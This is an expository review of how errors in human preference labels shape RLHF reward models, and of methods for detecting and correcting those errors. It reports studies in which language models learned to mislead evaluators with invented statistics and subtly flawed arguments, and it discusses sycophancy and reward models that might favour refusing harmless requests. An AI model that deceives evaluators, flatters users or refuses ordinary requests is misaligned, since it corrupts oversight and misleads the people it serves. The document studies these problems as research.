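A rater who doesn't check facts has to go by something else, such as how sure an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously or with authority. The tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, with instructions to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

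| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

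The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from small counts (6 out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57). The crowdworkers' shortfall was 5 points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones, a difference only slightly larger than would be expected from chance. The difference between assertive and ordinary answers (22 points against 16) could easily be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The study is stronger evidence that crowdworkers overlook most factual errors than that confident wording causes them to do so.

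These marks record errors, not preferences, but a separate group of crowdworkers scored the same answers for quality. Their scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that good answers tend to sound confident.

Overall impressions also affected judgments of fact. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different question. Its facts were no worse than usual, and annotators were told to judge them regardless of the request, yet they reported more factual errors. A rater who dislikes an answer may therefore also judge it less accurate, which makes her accuracy ratings a poor check on her preferences.

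### Wrong answers that persuade

A reward model trained on such raters' preferences may teach a chat model to sound right rather than be right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers for the first task, and an average of 34 tests per program determined correctness in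 the second. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Scores from a reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions | Scores from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

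The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy hardly improved in any of the three setups, although evaluators approved its answers more often.

The 58.5% figure is the most telling, because guessing between two options would be wrong half the time. With 250 questions, the margin of error is about ±6 points, so the evaluators probably did worse than guessing. Something in the answers must have drawn them to the wrong choice, and Wen and colleagues found likely causes, including invented statistics and subtly flawed arguments. Some faulty programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

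Later work has cast doubt on the training part of the study. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The chat model could therefore rarely find the right answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

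The three researchers repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with complete passages, a newer model and some other changes. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two setups. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. The paper doesn't mention this, and a developer who noticed that most passages were missing would normally fix it.

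The ICLR Blogposts criticism damages the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters much less for what the study shows about raters. The evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. However, they had only three minutes, which is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so raters with more time might do better.

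### Leans without an answer key

Ordinary preference data has no planted errors. Movva and colleagues studied what raters reward in seven datasets, using a method that finds the relevant features instead of starting from a list:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a series of numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
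3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the two don't match.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the choice between answers of equal length.

The regression is:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

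Here z measures how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. A change of −14 points means that the answer with the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other answer about 57%.

Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. Facts can therefore seldom show whether one of these leans is an error, and the last column of the table is a judgment about what an expert would probably think:

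| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Would an expert object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | Yes, if the request was dangerous |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | Rarely, since this is mostly taste |
| Chatbot Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't | −3 | Yes, the penalty is too small |
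| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | Yes, the penalty is too small |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | Yes, if the uncertainty was justified |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | No, it was mostly off topic |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | Only if the answer needed qualifying |

The strongest preference in the Arena data is against refusals of any kind. Many of these votes are reasonable, such as those against a chatbot that won't explain how to kill a Python process. But when Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often next to an unsafe answer that the voter had preferred. A safety expert would overturn those votes, and Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of them before training a reward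 model. The votes weren't mistakes by the voters' own standard, since nobody had told them to reward safety and the answers they chose did what they had asked.

The labels in HH-RLHF lean against violent or illegal help, which is the right direction, but the lean is weak. If such answers face only a 14-point penalty, they still win about 43% of the time against answers that refuse. Some of these wins are probably legitimate, because the feature descriptions are approximate and a request can sound more dangerous than it is. Even so, an expert would find more wrong labels here than among pairs with a much larger but harmless lean, such as the one against sustainability in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

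The Community Alignment annotators seem to have rejected answers about sustainability because the topic had little to do with the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. But a reward model trained on these sensible labels may still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even when a question calls for it.

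Raters in different datasets can also have opposite preferences. Answers with flippant jokes are more likely to win on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An expert check of one dataset is therefore weak evidence about the direction of errors in another. Features such as jokes are correlated with raters' choices but may not have caused them.

### Agreeing with the user

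Researchers have paid special attention to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to look for its origin. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in a separate set of pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

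No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Raters also favored truthful answers.

The regression holds the other features constant, so the effect of agreement applies to answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. Raters make an error when they give up accuracy for agreement, but not when they choose the more agreeable of two equally true answers, since the user may well be right. Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether people give up accuracy for agreement, and found that they usually, but not reliably, preferred a correction over a well-written answer that confirmed a user's false belief.

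A newer study separates justified agreement from the other kind. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had Gemini 3 Flash Preview judge whether the user's claim was valid and place each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grading method matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

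| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. Much of the apparent preference for flattery in that dataset is probably a preference for answers that agree with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to agree when they shouldn't have.

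The best candidate for a directional error is in Chatbot Arena, where voters favored validation of claims that the grader had rejected by 23.4 points. The lean toward validation in that dataset was also larger for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8). In HH-RLHF, it was smaller for high-stakes claims (2.9 points) than for low-stakes ones (12.5).

An expert would probably object to many of the Arena votes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error of about ±14 points. The reference is also a model's opinion on moral and interpersonal questions, where human experts often disagree.

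### Labels that favor long or flattering answers

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried to find the individual labels behind a bias. An influence function estimates how a model's performance would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a preference pair d, the influence is:

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

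Here ℓ(d) is the reward model's loss on the pair d, L_val is its loss on a small set of trusted pairs, and H describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained model. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels. The choice of trusted pairs determines what the method finds. To look for length bias, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and short. To look for sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and objective.

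They first tested the method on errors they introduced deliberately. In 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, they reversed either 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers or 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones. The method ranked a reversed label above an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% by chance.

They then applied the length version to the original labels and had people review the 100 most suspect pairs, along with 100 random ones:

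| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The 13% figure for random pairs (exact 95% interval about 7% to 21%) agrees well with the 9% to 18% from Yeh and colleagues' annotators, who could also decline to pick a winner. The 13% figure covers only the helpfulness part of the dataset.

Min and colleagues take the 47 wrong labels as a sign that labeler bias is common. The result shows that the method finds wrong labels, but it is weak evidence that more errors favor long answers than short ones. With trusted pairs whose chosen answers are short, the method will mostly flag labels that favor long answers, so the errors in the sample will tend to favor long answers even if the dataset contains just as many errors in the other direction.

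No preference data yet supports rater-state bias, the idea that distress changes what raters reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They distinguish it from sycophancy because the favored answer need not endorse any of the user's beliefs. The distress could come from the comparisons themselves or from other work, such as labeling harmful content for the same vendor. Public datasets usually lack the records needed to check this.

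## What happens when the labels are corrected

A model trained on wrong labels should improve when it is retrained on corrected ones. Retraining therefore tests whether the flagged labels were wrong and whether the mistakes mattered. The test is indirect, because cleaned data can produce a better model for reasons unrelated to the labels, and someone has to judge which model is better. Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

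### Adding mistakes on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added errors deliberately. They generated pairs of answers with a smaller language model, treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, and mislabeled a chosen share of the pairs. They then trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO and used the reward model to measure how often its new answers beat its old ones. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering prompts from HH-RLHF.

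When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, where the labels are no better than random.

The damage accelerates because each increase in random flips raises the number of labels needed by more than the last. Measuring a nearly even preference as well as with no flips takes about 6 times as many labels when 30% are flipped, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. The paper's warning that 10 extra points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points therefore applies only to very bad data. The noise estimates for HH-RLHF, 9% to 18%, are far below that level.

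Gao and colleagues put the usual noise rate at 20% to 40%, but this counts some of the disagreement between annotators as error. For MT-Bench they give 19% to 37%, which matches how often its human experts disagreed with each other when ties are excluded (19%) and included (37%).

The researchers tested three kinds of mistakes: label flips that were equally likely on every pair, mistakes that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in each answer's score. All three did similar harm, so the researchers concluded that the rate of mistakes matters and the type doesn't. But none of the three favors one kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't cover directional errors.

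Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine quality check could easily miss. One model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. The correlation between score and response length also rose as more labels were swapped, from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. Swapping half the labels at random removes any preference for length from them, so the 0.39 correlation must come from the model itself or from chance in training.

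Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a useful comparison, although its labels are reference answers instead of preferences. Studies disagree about how much label noise is safe in this kind of training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that, in most settings, training with up to 30% noise gives results close to those with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds measurable losses at 20% to 30% noise and no safe level. The effect of noise evidently depends on the model and the task.

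*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that a consistent error acts much like random noise if the model can't exploit it for extra reward. If the labels favor length or flattery, a chat model can easily exploit that by writing longer or more flattering answers.

### What repair achieved

Studies that corrected real datasets report gains of very different sizes:

| Study | Change to the training data | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
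|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 7% of HH-RLHF labels reversed, about 8% of pairs removed | Wins or ties against a model trained on the original data | – | 77% |
| Xu and colleagues | 25% of HH-RLHF labels reversed | Wins against the model before preference training | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 20% of TL;DR labels reversed | Same | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Song and colleagues | 1.8% of HH-RLHF labels reversed, 0.6% of pairs removed | Accuracy on the original test labels | 68.5% | 69.0% |
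| Song and colleagues | 5.2% of HH-RLHF pairs removed | Accuracy on 142 test pairs with reversed labels | 69.0% | 72.5% |
| Movva and colleagues | 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels reversed | Safety score on a reward-model benchmark | 8.9% | 46.2% |

To make the cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight reward models disagreed with. They removed pairs from the harmless subset if only one to three reward models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad. They kept the other pairs, including those where people wanted different things.

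The 77% win-or-tie rate comes from GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 prompts. Counting ties inflates the figure. If 30% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models each win or tie 65% of the time. But the original model won only 23%, so the cleaned model was ahead unless ties made up at least 54%. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. This is weaker evidence because the two models had different test sets, and cleaning had made the cleaned model's set easier.

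In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the improvement on HH-RLHF is too large to be sampling error, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared answers to about 4,000 prompts. The 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could easily be chance.

Another result from the same paper makes it harder to credit the gain to correct labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on AI labels and a small share of the reversed "human" labels, which they treated as ground truth. The reward model agreed with the ground truth on 89.6% of the HH-RLHF test pairs. Yet a chat model trained on its labels won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the ground truth. Labels that are less accurate by the researchers' own standard can evidently produce a higher-scoring model, perhaps because they are more consistent and easier to learn.

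Song and colleagues changed far fewer pairs and gained 0.5 to 0.6 points overall, depending on whether they also repaired or removed wrong test labels. This is about what Wu's experiment would suggest. If swapping 10% of labels at random lowered the result by 0.9 points, repairing 2.4% of the data should raise it by roughly 0.2.

The gains of 3.5 and 3.1 points on repaired test pairs amount to only 5 more correct answers out of 142, and 3 more out of the 97 pairs where at least two AI models confirmed the error. Both gains come from the version that deleted every flagged pair without checking whether its label was wrong. The version with checked repairs gained only two answers on the 142 pairs. The effect is small but probably real. When Song and colleagues restarted training from a late checkpoint with five random seeds, every run on the repaired data beat every run on the original data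 on these pairs, by 3.6 points on average.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Two of the researchers behind HH-Clean later compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, call their benchmark PrefCleanBench. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, and GPT-4o compared its answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the original data. A reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning also scored the answers. In the table, the percentage is the share of wins and ties, and the number in parentheses is the change in average score:

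| What the researchers did | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed pairs that most of six reward models contradicted | 70.5% (+1.29) | 65% (+0.14) | 77% (+2.16) | 75% (+0.33) |
| Reversed those labels instead | 69.5% (+1.01) | 63.5% (−0.08) | 55% (−3.14) | 49.5% (−1.05) |
| Removed pairs that all six contradicted | 61.5% (+0.28) | 63% (−0.06) | 52.5% (−3.05) | 52% (−1.30) |
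| Reversed those labels instead | 62.5% (+0.84) | 63% (−0.09) | 55.5% (−3.12) | 42% (−1.14) |
| Removed pairs that GPT-4o contradicted | 49% (+0.11) | 67.5% (+0.08) | 73% (+0.61) | 47% (−0.85) |
| Reversed those labels instead | 57% (−0.24) | 58.5% (−0.12) | 62.5% (−0.57) | 51.5% (−1.21) |
| Kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 76% (+0.72) | 63.5% (−0.11) | 78% (+0.72) | 55% (+0.01) |

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels, giving a higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons where Yeh and Li tried both. This is unsurprising. If 15 of 100 labels are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time will disagree with 12 wrong labels and 17 right ones. Reversing all 29 would fix 12 labels but make 17 others wrong, leaving 20 wrong labels in the dataset. Removing the 29 pairs would leave only 3 wrong labels among 71.

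Reversing flagged labels makes sense when most of them are wrong. Yeh and colleagues had found that most labels in HH-RLHF contradicted by every reward model were wrong, and reversing such labels in that dataset gave a higher score than removing them.

If a model improves after retraining on filtered data, that doesn't necessarily mean the removed labels were wrong. The method in the last row of the table doesn't check labels. It keeps the prompts to which a tagging model assigns the most topics and intentions, yet on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF it had the highest share of wins and ties of all 13 methods. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that most reward models had contradicted, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Removing these pairs can improve a model even if every label is right.

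### Judges with the cleaner's taste

If a cleaning model is biased toward long answers and removes the labels that favor short ones, the retrained chat model will write longer answers. A judge with the same bias will rate those answers higher, even if every removed label was right.

HH-Clean is open to this objection. Yeh and colleagues say their reward models were typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and GPT-4o then judged the result. Xu and colleagues' judge came from a different company than the models they trained, although different AI models can still share preferences. The fairest general test is Song and colleagues' accuracy on the original test labels, because people chose those labels. The gain on that test was also among the smallest, partly because the researchers changed so little of the data.

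PrefCleanBench gives mixed evidence on whether cleaning preference data helps. Removing pairs by a majority vote of reward models produced the highest average score on all four datasets when another reward model judged the results, but the best result on only one when GPT-4o judged them. This would be expected if reward models tend to favor the same responses. In another test on HelpSteer2, with a different training algorithm, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 70.5% of prompts when GPT-4o judged, but its average reward-model score fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

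On the other hand, GPT-4o did not favor models trained on data it had cleaned. Removing the pairs whose labels it disagreed with gave a win-or-tie rate of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also had people judge 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o. Similar preferences in the cleaner and the judge therefore don't explain every gain, but they could easily inflate some. The best check would be for experts to compare the two models' answers to random prompts blind.

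### Why one directional correction gained so much

Movva and colleagues tested their reward model on RewardBench 2 before and after reversing up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes against refusals. On the benchmark's safety questions, where random choices score 25%, the model's score rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

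A score of 8.9% is a sign of directional error, because random noise would push the model toward 25%, not below it. Training on the votes had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

The wrong labels that Song and colleagues corrected had done much less damage. The other training pairs had mostly outweighed them, so correcting them could add little. The model trained on the original data chose the better answer in 69.0% of the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, close to its 69.2% accuracy on the rest of the test set, excluding confirmed errors. During training, its choices also came to match only 41% of the confirmed wrong labels in its training data, compared with 71% of the clean ones.

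The choice of test also affects the measured gain. RewardBench 2's safety score measures the behavior that Movva and colleagues corrected, whereas Song and colleagues averaged over every topic in HH-RLHF. If safety questions made up 5% of a general test, a 37-point gain on those questions would raise the overall score by less than 2 points.

Testing on the original raters' labels can hide a successful correction, because those labels contain the same bias as the training labels. A reward model that no longer favors longer answers would lose points for correctly choosing the shorter answer wherever the raters had wrongly chosen the longer one.

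Directional corrections can also change how models rank. When Movva and colleagues applied the reversed votes to the Arena's ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. But on MultiPref, switching to the experts' labels usually left the order unchanged.

The 37-point gain was measured on a reward model, not on a chat model trained with it, and at 46.2% the reward model still fails more than half of the safety questions. The gain would also be less useful if the model had learned to favor refusals of harmless requests. But the result shows that correcting a small number of labels can have a large effect when the errors all go in the same direction.

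### Training that tolerates mistakes

Instead of finding the wrong labels, a developer can change the training method to allow for them. If labels flip at random with a known probability r, she can replace the usual loss ℓ for each pair with:

$$\frac{(1-r)\,\ell(\text{recorded label}) - r\,\ell(\text{reversed label})}{1-2r}$$

The average of this expression over the random flips equals the loss on the correct labels. The rDPO method uses this kind of correction, but the developer has to know the flip rate and assume it applies to the whole dataset.

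Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate each rater's reliability during training instead. Their method alternates between two steps, much like the Dawid-Skene model. First, it estimates the chance w that a label is right from the rater's reliability η and the probability p that the current model assigns to the recorded choice:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Then it trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, and updates each rater's reliability to the average w of her labels. Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 20%. If the rater is 90% reliable, her label has a 69% chance of being right. If she is 60% reliable, the chance is 27%, and the reversed label gets most of the weight in training.

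On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. Mistral-7B had the largest gain, 7 points, on data based on UltraFeedback when the reliability estimate started at 90%. It gained only 2 to 3 points with the three other starting values that Cao and colleagues tried.

Neither method removes a bias that raters share. In the honey example, suppose nine raters in ten pick the answer that recommends honey for a baby, and the model learns to give that answer a 90% chance of being preferred. A pediatrician with an estimated reliability of 80% then labels the other answer as better. By the formula, her label has only a 31% chance of being right, so the training treats it as a probable mistake and lowers her estimated reliability. Cao and colleagues warn that the method could fail if the starting model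 is badly misaligned. Pan and colleagues point out that methods for learning from noisy labels mostly assume uniform error rates, but mistakes in preference data depend on the pair.

### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Trusted labels can reveal a bias that crowd workers share, if the people who provide them don't have it. Suppose a crowd picks the longer answer in 72% of 100,000 pairs, and experts relabel a random sample of 400. In that sample, the crowd picked the longer answer 71% of the time and the experts picked it 59% of the time. The crowd therefore overstated the preference for longer answers by 12 percentage points in the sample, and subtracting this from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 60% for the whole dataset.

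The better the 100,000 crowd labels predict the experts' choices, the more they improve the estimate. If the crowd and the experts disagree on 20% of pairs, as in the earlier example of raters who favor length, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about ±4.2 points, compared with ±4.8 from the 400 expert labels alone. Weighting the correction optimally reduces the margin to ±3.9, but collecting more crowd labels can't reduce it much further.

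ABC-Align, the method from Frankel and colleagues, applies this idea to each training step and lowers the error further by accepting a little bias. It combines three estimates of how the model should change: one from the trusted labels, one from the biased labels on the same pairs, and one from the biased labels on the large dataset. With a large enough biased dataset, the best weight for the trusted labels is:

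$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

B is the bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variation in the trusted labels that the biased ones can't predict. The weight ranges from 0, which leaves all the bias in, to 1, which removes it completely. In the example, a 12-point bias and 400 expert labels give a weight of about 0.97. With 10 expert labels the weight would be 0.48, because chance differences among so few labels could cause as much error as the bias.

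In practice, nobody knows B in advance, so the method adjusts the weights during training. In Frankel and colleagues' experiments, training relied almost entirely on the AI labels when those labels were accurate, and settled on a mixture when they were biased. The researchers report better results than with earlier correction methods. Their largest preference experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model.

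For the estimate to apply to the whole dataset, the trusted pairs have to be a random sample of it, and a random sample contains few examples of rare problems. A mistake that affects 1% of pairs, such as recommending honey for a baby, would appear in only about four of 400. To correct it, a developer would have to search for such pairs and have experts label them separately.
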